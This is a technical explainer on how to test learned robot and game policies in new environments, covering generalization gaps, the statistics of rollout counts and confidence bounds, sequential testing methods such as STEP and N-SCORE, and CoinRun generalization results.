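# Testing learned policies in new environments: what it costs, how to design the tests, and what cheaper measures can replace

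## What it means to test a policy in a new environment distribution

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Examples include the network that steers a driverless car, a game-playing program, a robot's controller, and a language model that works through a job on a computer one action at a time. Developers train a policy in one environment and usually mean to use it in others, where it may do badly even if it did very well in training. The direct test is to run the policy in those other environments and count its successes. That takes machines, rooms, people and time, so developers also look for measures that need fewer resources and might predict the count.

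A robot arm might learn to clear tables in a laboratory and then go to work in people's homes. A *rollout* is one complete run, which starts with a laid table and ends when the arm clears it, fails or reaches a time limit. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts in which the arm clears the table. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example, a household manipulator trained in a controlled setting. It treats every home as a shifted condition because pots, pans and clothes differ between households and between countries.

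A test also needs a definition of success. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot's task by a distribution of starting states, a language instruction, and a function that maps the whole sequence of states and actions to 0 (failure) or 1 (success). Counting a chipped plate in the sink as a success rather than a failure raises the success rate without any change in the robot.

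### The quantity a test estimates

An *environment distribution* is the range of environments a policy may meet, together with how often each occurs. For the arm it covers kitchens, tables, dishes, lamps, clutter and the spot where the owner happens to park the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, write the target of a test as

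$$\mu^* = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{env}}}\left[M(X, \pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $X$ is one environment drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{env}}$, and $M$ is a score between 0 and 1 for running the policy in that environment. $\mu^*$ is the average score over environments, each weighted by how often it comes up. If $M$ is pass-or-fail, $\mu^*$ is the expected success rate. $M$ can also give partial credit, such as for a half-cleared table.

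A policy's success rate depends on how often it meets each situation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the arm clears 95% of tables set only with plates and 40% of tables with wine glasses on them. If one laboratory table in ten has glasses, the success rate in the laboratory is 89.5%. If four home tables in ten have them, the success rate in homes is 73%, although the homes contain nothing that the laboratory lacked. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar case in which engineers train a manipulator on ten chores and look only at the average. Training sacrifices performance on floor sweeping, which users then request far more often than the engineers had assumed.

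The *generalization gap* is the difference between the expected score on the training distribution and the expected score on the target distribution:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mu^*_{\text{train}} - \mu^*_{\text{target}}$$

In the wine-glass example the gap is 16.5 percentage points. The definition comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where "zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training in the target environments before the test. Researchers often report the gap, but it is easy to misread. A policy that acts at random will probably score as badly in homes as in the laboratory, and so have a gap of zero. The target environments may also be easier than the training ones, in which case a small gap doesn't show good generalization.

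Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap. If policy A scores higher than policy B in the test but has a much larger gap, a developer who plans to use the policy in another setting might prefer B, because its training score seems a better guide to how it will perform there. This assumes the gap will be similar in the untested setting, which nobody has checked at that point. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging policies by their score in the target setting and keeping the gap as a secondary measure, for instance to break ties. For someone deciding whether to ship the table-clearing arm to known homes, the target score is the one that matters.

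### What "out of distribution" leaves unsaid

Researchers call a test *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when its environments come from a different distribution than the training environments. The label does not specify how much the environments differ, so a claim that the arm "clears 90% of tables out of distribution" could refer to a new tablecloth or to a new country. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed precise definition of OOD data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of data that are called OOD, and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

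*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, and that a model can hardly handle even all reasonable shifts at once. A claim about out-of-distribution (OOD) performance therefore needs to describe both distributions. Robotics papers often omit this description. Gao and colleagues found that each study chooses its own forms of generalization and test conditions, usually with little explanation, so success rates from two papers are seldom comparable.

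Some of the description concerns how the test conditions relate to the training range. Give the laboratory a height-adjustable table and a dimmer switch. The developers train the arm at every height from 65 to 80 cm under bright light, and at every light level with the table at 80 cm. A home can then differ from the laboratory in these ways:

- **A new draw from the training range.** The table is 72 cm high and the light is bright. The exact setting may never have come up in training, but it lies among settings that did. Kirk and colleagues call this interpolation.
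- **A new combination of familiar values.** The table is 65 cm high and the light is dim. The arm has worked at that height and in that light, never in both together. Their term is combinatorial interpolation.
- **A value outside the range.** The table is a coffee table, 45 cm high. This is extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise roughly in that order. They also expect unfamiliar categories (a type of object absent from training) to be harder than unfamiliar amounts of something familiar. For extrapolation, they see no reason to expect a policy from standard reinforcement learning (learning from a reward signal) to behave correctly unless its developers add prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or a way to adapt on the spot. This ordering rests on argument, and a particular policy may well depart from it. It explains why a single "generalization" score can be misleadingly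 high. A test made up mostly of new draws from the training range will give a good score even if the policy can't handle a coffee table.

The same object can also be familiar to one part of a system and new to another. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) studied a three-jointed robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. An encoder network, trained on images of cubes in eight colours, compressed camera images into ten numbers. A second network, which chose the movements, was trained on only four of those colours. The team tested the policies with these four colours, with colours that only the encoder had been trained on, and with colours new to both networks. They repeated the three tests with a sphere in place of the cube, and finally tested the policies on a real robot. They specified what "out of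 distribution" meant in each of these seven test environments.

### Why a recorded data set is not enough

An image classifier is fairly easy to test in new surroundings. Researchers can photograph dishes in a few hundred homes, label the photographs once, and score any number of classifiers on them. This works because a classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph it gets next.

The arm runs in *closed loop*, meaning that its actions determine what it observes next. If it knocks over a glass three seconds in, every later image contains the toppled glass and perhaps a puddle. A recording of somebody else clearing tables contains only the states that person reached, and a new policy will reach others. When the environment's dynamics are complex and unknown, we cannot compute the distribution of states a policy visits and can only sample it by running the policy (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell,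 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

*Imitation learning*, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations, shows how much this matters. Suppose the learned policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$, on average, in the states the expert visits, and a task lasts $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in the expert's states, so the chance that it makes any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake it may be in a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where nothing limits its errors, and it can lose up to $T$ further steps. On average, the policy therefore loses at most $T^2\epsilon$ more steps than the expert, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on $T$ separate images.

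Ross and colleagues stress that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the length. They cite a sequence prediction problem in which a model learns to produce each item from the correct previous item but at test time has to work from its own previous output. For an error rate of 1% and a length of 100, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one for the same model on recorded data.

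Later theory has both softened and sharpened this result. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the quadratic growth, even one that may query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) then showed that a change of training objective, to the logarithmic loss, gives a guarantee in which the length of the task does not appear. The guarantee limits how far the learned policy's rollouts can differ statistically from the expert's, by a quantity proportional to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, for $n$ demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. (The length can return through $|\Pi|$: a learner that picks a separate rule for every time step has more candidates the longer the task.)

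Both of these results suit discrete actions, such as moves on a board or words in a sentence. A robot arm's actions are continuous, and a learned joint angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some control problems the error on execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself damps out small disturbances. The result applies to any method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy.

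The paper also simulates one of these problems. Plain imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a learned random process, drifted less, and committing to four or eight actions at a time (*action chunking*) helped further. Sending the system no commands still beat every learned policy in the end. The problem is deliberately difficult, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. The paper also proves that plain imitation works when the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, chunked actions and more varied data.

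A policy with a given error on recorded data may perform almost perfectly or fail completely, depending on the kind of action, the form of the policy, the spread of the data and how easily mistakes can be repaired. Ross and colleagues measure the last of these with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, $u$ is small if the worst mistake is setting a plate down crooked, and large if it is smashing a glass. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. This is a much better bound when mistakes are easy to repair, but $\epsilon$ can only be measured by running the policy.

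Errors compound in the laboratory too, but an unfamiliar kitchen makes this worse by raising the chance of the first mistake. Homes add a further complication because conditions stay the same during a rollout. Sinha and colleagues observe that a vision model trains on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, while a car on any one trip will probably meet only one kind. Similarly, five hundred camera frames from one dim kitchen amount to far fewer than five hundred independent tests of the arm.

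### What a test is for

An evaluator may want to know how well the policy will do, which of two policies is better, or where the policy fails. Each question calls for a different choice of environments, so running one set of trials to answer all three, as people tend to do, rarely works.

To estimate how well the arm will do in homes, the evaluator has to draw homes at random from the distribution named in advance and report a range for $\mu^*$ along with the average. Badithela and colleagues ask for an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, however the scores are distributed. That guarantee assumes independent random draws, so it does not apply to a test in twenty homes that belong to the developers' friends.

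A less representative sample of homes can be enough to compare two policies. The evaluator runs both in the same homes with the same dishes in the same places, so that an awkward kitchen makes the task harder for both. If the chosen homes are all a bit too easy, the success rates will be too high, but the difference between them may still show which policy is better. The ranking can be wrong, however, if one policy is better with plates, the other is better with glasses, and the homes have too few glasses.

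To find failures, the tester searches for conditions that look likely to break the policy, for example by setting out glasses, dimming the light or lowering the table. The failure rate in such a search provides little information about $\mu^*$, because the tester chose the conditions for their difficulty. An average, however, hides failures that a search would find. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three hypothetical agents that all average a return of 10 while conditions drift steadily away from training. One agent's return stays level, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. Success rates can also hide the type of failure. An arm that drops plates and an arm that skillfully stacks them in the wrong cupboard (*goal misgeneralization*, competent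 pursuit of an unintended goal) both score zero.

### Proxy measures

Real trials are expensive for mundane reasons. Badithela and colleagues list them: few can run in parallel, a person often has to write down the outcome, and someone has to put everything back before the next attempt. A *proxy measure* is a cheaper number that stands in for the success rate in the target environments. The main families are these:

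- Physics simulators compute what would happen to a modelled arm on a modelled table.
- World models are learned networks that predict what the policy would observe after each action, so that the policy can act inside the prediction.
- Offline scores come from recorded data without running the policy, and validation loss, the error on held-out demonstrations, is the commonest.
- Predictive red-teaming estimates, also without rollouts, whether a policy will succeed under a specified change of conditions.
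- Proxy tasks are small, cheap problems that share a component with the real one. Träuble and colleagues tested how well a simple network could read off facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's output under unfamiliar conditions. It took about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a reaching policy, and it reliably predicted which encoders led to policies that generalized.

Researchers often judge a proxy by its *rank correlation* with real results, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the two agree on the order of several policies. If a simulator scores every policy exactly 20 points too high, its rank correlation is a perfect 1. Its scores would always identify the best table-clearing arm but overstate that arm's performance in a home by 20 points.

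## How many rollouts a reliable answer takes

Whether a proxy measure is worth using depends on what the real trials would cost. For a robot, that cost is a product:

$$\text{hours} = \text{checkpoints} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{environments} \times \text{rollouts per environment} \times \frac{\text{minutes per rollout}}{60}$$

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy from one point in training. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Developers often train with several seeds to see how much of the result was luck. Suppose the makers of the table-clearing arm have 20 checkpoints from each of 3 training runs and want to test each checkpoint ten times in each of 30 homes. That takes 18,000 rollouts. At three minutes per rollout, including laying the table again, the testing takes 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks for one robot, not counting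 the time needed to get the robot into each home.

Real evaluations are smaller but still take a lot of work. One comparison of a general-purpose policy with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labour. It is cited in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands.

Some questions don't need every factor. A company that will ship one particular checkpoint can test that checkpoint and ignore the other seeds. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better needs several training runs, because the same method can produce good and bad policies. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this variation to the networks' different random starting weights and the different stream of experience each agent then sees. Even in a simple maze, the best and worst of 30 agents trained with one algorithm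 performed very differently.

More rollouts of the same policy can't make up for too few training runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) split the variance of scores in five control tasks into one part due to training and another due to the choice of test episodes. With ten training runs, raising the number of test episodes per run from ten to 100 would have reduced the variance only slightly. Noisier tasks might benefit more.

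### The margin around a success rate

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate, and count each rollout as 1 or 0. The variance of one outcome is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $n$, so the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. At a true rate of 50%, this margin is 31 percentage points with 10 rollouts, 14 with 50 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts.

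The formula breaks down when every rollout has the same outcome. If the arm clears ten tables out of ten, plugging in $p = 1$ gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by keeping every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat{p}$, with the standard error computed at that value of $p$ rather than at $\hat{p}$. Solving for the two endpoints, with $z = 1.96$, gives

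$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for the true success rate after each possible result of ten trials. The interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes, 49% to 94% for eight, and 24% to 76% for five.

Abuelsamen nonetheless found that ten was the most common number of real trials per task or condition among 39 papers on robot hands that gave a count. Another 19 papers reported real-robot experiments without saying how many trials they ran, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for their percentages. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, also runs ten episodes per task, but it reports only totals across tasks because ten episodes are too few for a claim about a single task. It recommends at least 100 for such a claim.

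### Telling two policies apart

Comparing policies takes more rollouts than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain and their variances add. The usual calculation fixes two error rates. Here the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equally good policies, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). The number of rollouts for each policy is then roughly

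$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 rollouts per policy, or nine hours for both policies at three minutes a rollout. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 per policy, or 156 hours for both. Most of the increase comes from dividing by the square of the gap, which is a sixteenth as large when the gap is a quarter as large. For the intermediate case of 60% against 70%, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives about 356 trials per policy.

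Testing both policies under the same conditions, in matched pairs, can reduce the number of rollouts needed. If both policies clear an easy table or both fail on a hard one, the difference within that pair is zero and adds no noise. The saving depends on the *discordance rate*, the share of pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. Two unrelated sets of results with success rates of 50% and 70% would disagree half the time. If matching lowers this to 30%, Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough, or 114 rollouts in total, compared with 186 for separate samples. (His formula for separate samples differs slightly from the one above and gives 93 per policy.) The 30% is an assumption, and at 50% discordance the saving disappears.

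*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about language models. Testing two models on the same questions reduces the variance of the difference between their average scores by twice the covariance between their expected scores on each question, divided by the number of questions. Pairing therefore helps as long as the models tend to do badly on the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

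Comparing 20 checkpoints with one another involves 190 pairs. If all the checkpoints were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten false positives on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for all of them, including any that a researcher might have left out of the paper.

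Picking the checkpoint with the highest observed success rate tends to overstate how good it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 50 separate rollouts, the highest observed rate will be around 63%, purely by luck. The evaluator needs fresh rollouts of the chosen checkpoint before quoting its success rate.

### More environments or more repeats

All of these margins assume independent rollouts. Ten rollouts in one kitchen are not independent draws from the population of homes, since they share the same lamp, table and wine glasses. Let the arm's success rate vary from home to home with variance $\sigma_b^2$ (*between* homes), and let outcomes in a given home vary with average variance $\sigma_w^2$ (*within* homes). For $E$ randomly chosen homes and $m$ rollouts in each, the variance of the overall success rate is

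$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{E\,m}$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose the arm succeeds 60% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The between-home variance is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. One rollout in a random home has a total variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the within-home variance is $0.24 - 0.0625 = 0.1775$.

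Running 20 rollouts in each of 5 homes gives a standard error of about 0.12, while running 2 in each of 50 homes, also 100 in total, gives 0.055. Even unlimited rollouts in the five homes would only reduce the standard error to 0.11. An evaluator who treated the 100 rollouts in five homes as independent would report 0.049, less than half the true figure. Those 100 rollouts provide about as much information as 17 rollouts in 17 different homes.

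Miller derives the same split for language models, with questions in place of homes and repeated answers in place of rollouts. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On DROP, a reading test in which several questions refer to the same passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

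The same reasoning applies to claims about unfamiliar objects. Abuelsamen estimates that testing 20 objects five times each, for 100 trials in total, still gives a margin of error near 20 points, and that a margin of 10 points takes about 93 objects. The estimate counts all the trials on an object as a single trial, so it's somewhat pessimistic. Of the 40 papers that stated how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

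Tasks run in sequence can affect each other's results. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, nobody resets the scene between jobs, so a badly placed part can spoil the next job too. The paper concludes that the statistical unit must be the whole run, unless the analysis models the dependence between jobs. It also notes that the standard corrections for grouped data can be unreliable with few runs.

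*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran a robot agent 50 times on each of 54 task variants, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. With six rollouts per variant, 95% of the samples gave an overall score between 30.65 and 38.51, around a mean of 34.59, which is fairly stable for so few repeats. But every sample contained the same 54 variants, so the range covers only performance on those variants and leaves out the $\sigma_b^2/E$ term.

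Taken alone, the variance formula always favours a new home over another rollout in an old one. In practice a new home takes time to set up. Let $c_e$ be the set-up time per home and $c_r$ the time per rollout. A budget of $B$ hours pays for $E = B/(c_e + m\,c_r)$ homes. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_e + m\,c_r)$$

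When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on $m$: $m\,\sigma_b^2 c_r$, which grows with the number of repeats, and $\sigma_w^2 c_e/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_e}{c_r} \cdot \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

Repeats are worthwhile when set-up is slow or when homes are much alike. If "a new environment" just means a different tablecloth, which takes as long to change as one rollout, the best number of repeats is about two. With an hour of set-up and three-minute rollouts, it is between seven and eight. For a budget of 45 hours, the options look like this:

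| Rollouts per home | Homes visited | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 37 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 32 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 22 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 12 | 7.4 |

The optimum is flat, so rough estimates of the variances are good enough. A pilot with at least two rollouts in each of several homes can provide them.

When 60 policies (20 checkpoints from each of 3 runs) share a visit, an hour of set-up adds only one minute per policy, and the best number of repeats per home falls to one. The original plan of ten rollouts per policy in each of 30 homes would take 930 hours, including set-up, and give each policy a standard error of 5.2 points. One rollout per policy in each of 232 homes would take about as long and give a standard error of 3.2 points. It would also produce matched pairs for every comparison, but 232 willing households may be hard to find.

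### When no failure occurs

Suppose the arm never breaks anything in $n$ independent rollouts. Its true breakage rate could still be some small $f$. The chance of $n$ clean rollouts is $(1-f)^n$, and the largest rate that isn't implausible at the 5% level satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a perfect record over 20 rollouts rules out only breakage rates above about 15% (3/20). *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which corresponds to a failure rate of up to 16.8%. This limit is higher because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three allows 5% on one side.

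Showing that the arm breaks something in fewer than 1% of rollouts takes 300 rollouts without a breakage, or 15 hours of testing. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000. One breakage in 300 rollouts would raise the upper bound on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need about 475 rollouts in total, with no second breakage, to bring it back to 1%.

Repeating rollouts in the same home weakens this argument. If 5% of homes have a glass-topped table that the arm always cracks, a test with ten rollouts in each of 30 homes has a 21% chance of including no such table ($0.95^{30}$). In that case, the evaluator would see 300 clean rollouts and claim a breakage rate below 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

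### Stopping early

In a conventional test, the evaluator fixes the number of rollouts in advance and analyses the results once. This wastes rollouts if one policy is plainly better after ten. But stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant, or adding another 20 rollouts if it just misses significance, invalidates the test, because each extra analysis is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. With ten equally spaced analyses, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 19%.

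Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed the problem by applying Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, repeatedly to simulated results. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit. Their alternative, STEP, allows the evaluator to look after every trial:

1. Before the first rollout, the evaluator sets the acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the maximum number of rollouts per policy, say 50.
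2. A program considers every possible running score, such as 5 successes for the old policy and 10 for the new one after 12 rollouts each. It calculates how likely each score would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for a range of shared success rates, because the false-alarm limit has to hold whatever the true rate is.
3. The program divides the 5% evenly into a *risk budget* of 0.1 points per step. For each step, it marks as many scores as possible as stopping points while keeping the total false-alarm risk within the budget released so far. Scores that equal policies would rarely reach use up the least budget.
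4. The evaluator runs one rollout of each policy and looks up the score. The table says either to stop and name the better policy, or to run another pair.
5. If there is still no decision after 50 rollouts each, the result is "undecided". This doesn't show that the policies are equal.

The number of rollouts STEP saves depends on the size of the gap in success rates. In one hardware test, a two-armed robot folded towels, succeeding in 56% of 50 rollouts with an earlier checkpoint and 92% with a later one. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts of each. In another test, a single policy cleaned up a spill, succeeding 80% of the time with familiar towels and mugs and 28% with unfamiliar ones. Eight rollouts per condition were enough. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 rollouts increased the number needed only from 19 to 23 in the first test and from 8 to 13 in the second, so a high maximum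 adds few rollouts.

Both tests reused a few starting arrangements (five for the towel task and ten in each condition of the spill task). The variance formula above implies that their results are better evidence about those arrangements than about towels and spills in general.

The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and the savings over a fixed batch can be much larger. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, which matches the 32% figure, STEP needed 392 rollouts per policy, the two earlier methods needed 554 and 578, and a fixed batch would have used 1,500.

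Small differences in success rate still take many rollouts to detect. The Octo policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 rollouts when distracting objects were present a fifth of the time, and in 59% when they were present two fifths of the time. None of the sequential tests could show whether the drop was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a maximum of about 500 rollouts would have been needed.

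The two conditions differed in only a fifth of the draws, which made the effect of distractors harder to detect than necessary. If the nine-point drop was real, the gap between "always distractors" and "never distractors" would be 45 points, and detecting it would take only about 15 rollouts of each, according to the sample-size formula. The conditions that best show whether clutter hurts therefore differ from those that represent real kitchens, and some methods choose test conditions adaptively for this reason.

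STEP handles only success and failure. An arm that clears nine plates out of ten before dropping the last scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of rollouts, the stake changes to

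$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right]$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The method sets $\xi$ from earlier results only. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and a theorem (Ville's inequality) limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. For example, if $\xi = 0.5$ and the new arm keeps scoring 0.8 against 0.4, the stake grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

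On existing rollouts from a large Toyota Research Institute study, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 286 hardware rollouts, compared with 376 for STEP on plain success and 500 in the fixed batch. In simulation the numbers were 598, 1,280 and 2,000. Most of this reduction seems to come from partial credit, since an older betting method needed about as many rollouts as N-SCORE on the same partial-credit data (260 on hardware and 604 in simulation), and STEP still needed the fewest on plain success. Two of the ten comparisons remained undecided with every method.

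Comparing policies on partial credit gives a faster decision, but it measures average progress rather than how often a policy completes the task. A robot arm that always clears nine of ten plates and drops the tenth has a higher average score than one that clears all ten on half its attempts and freezes on the rest. But the first arm never completes the task, so an owner may prefer the second.

A test that stops early also doesn't give a good estimate of either success rate. It tends to stop when the observed gap between them happens to be large, so it usually overestimates the gap. Abuelsamen notes that an ordinary interval such as Wilson's loses its guarantee after early stopping, and recommends a *confidence sequence*, an interval designed to remain valid each time the results are checked.

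### A guaranteed minimum for a new setting

Someone about to deploy the arm may need only assurance that it succeeds often enough, rather than a comparison. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) provides a worst-case lower bound on the success rate. The standard method takes the number of successes and finds the lowest true rate at which a result that good would still occur at least 5% of the time. Because successes come in whole numbers, this bound is usually more cautious than it needs to be. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence level exactly 95% and the bound as tight as possible. The drawback is that two evaluators with identical results can get slightly different bounds.

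For continuous scores, one method bounds the whole distribution instead of the average. It computes the share of rollouts that scored below each level, then raises every share by the same margin, which depends on the number of rollouts. This can reveal that a policy with a good average has a long tail of terrible runs.

Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task, they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and compared them with the result of 1,000 rollouts. The success-rate bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Changing colours hurt performance badly on two tasks and little on the other three, and they found no clear reason for the difference. They conclude that policies have to be tested directly in a new setting, at least when nothing is known about how it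 differs from training.

On hardware, they tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. They added other objects in two different ways and ran 50 rollouts of each:

| New setting | Successes | Observed rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another red object in view | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3.5% |
| Other objects, none of them red | 38 of 50 | 76% | 64.1% |

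A user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the policy's performance in the setting without red objects, but the setting with a red object clearly needs more training data. The team had guessed which change would lower the success rate, and the rollouts measured by how much.

The same bounds can compare policies. Using published results for two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, the team calculated a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three unfamiliar settings, so RT-2 was better in each. This method can take more data than testing the difference directly, but it also indicates how good each policy is.

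All these guarantees require independent rollouts under unchanging conditions. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a sunset during testing, which changes the light for later rollouts. They advise writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the test. Methods that correct simulated results with a few real trials, such as Badithela and colleagues' method, also guarantee their intervals only for the distribution of environments from which the real trials were drawn.

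More rollouts don't protect the estimate against a change in that distribution. In the earlier wine-glass example, 1,000 rollouts in separate homes would put the arm's success rate at about 73%, with a margin of 3 points. If glasses then appear on seven tables in ten, up from four, over the holidays, the rate drops to 56.5%, far outside the interval, although neither the arm nor the statistics have changed.

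An evaluator can bound the drop in success rate in advance, but only by making an assumption about the shift. If the shift moves at most a fraction $d$ of the probability from some environments to others, the success rate can change by at most $d$. Here $d$ is 0.3, so the evaluator could have promised a success rate of only about 40% over the holidays. The actual drop is 16.5 points. The evaluator can't estimate $d$ from the 1,000 rollouts and has to rely on knowledge of how people set their tables.

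## Experiments in games: tests that separate the intended goal from its correlates

Measuring a success rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 rollouts. That is 480 hours of testing for the table-clearing arm, but a few hours on one processor core for a simple video game, plus the computing needed to run the policy's network. Quick simulated rollouts also allowed Träuble and colleagues to compare about 10,000 policies.

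Games also give the experimenter more control. A program generates each level from a random number, so the experimenter knows which levels the policy trained on and which ones test it. The experimenter can also change one feature and leave the rest alone, which is harder in a real kitchen, where moving the table changes the light that falls on it.

### New levels from the same generator

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the rollout, and the coin is the only source of reward. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never met, with 10,000 rollouts behind each figure. With the stronger of two network designs,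 the success rates were:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

An agent that had almost perfected 100 levels failed on every third new one. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 training levels and did not fall to one point until there were 64,000.

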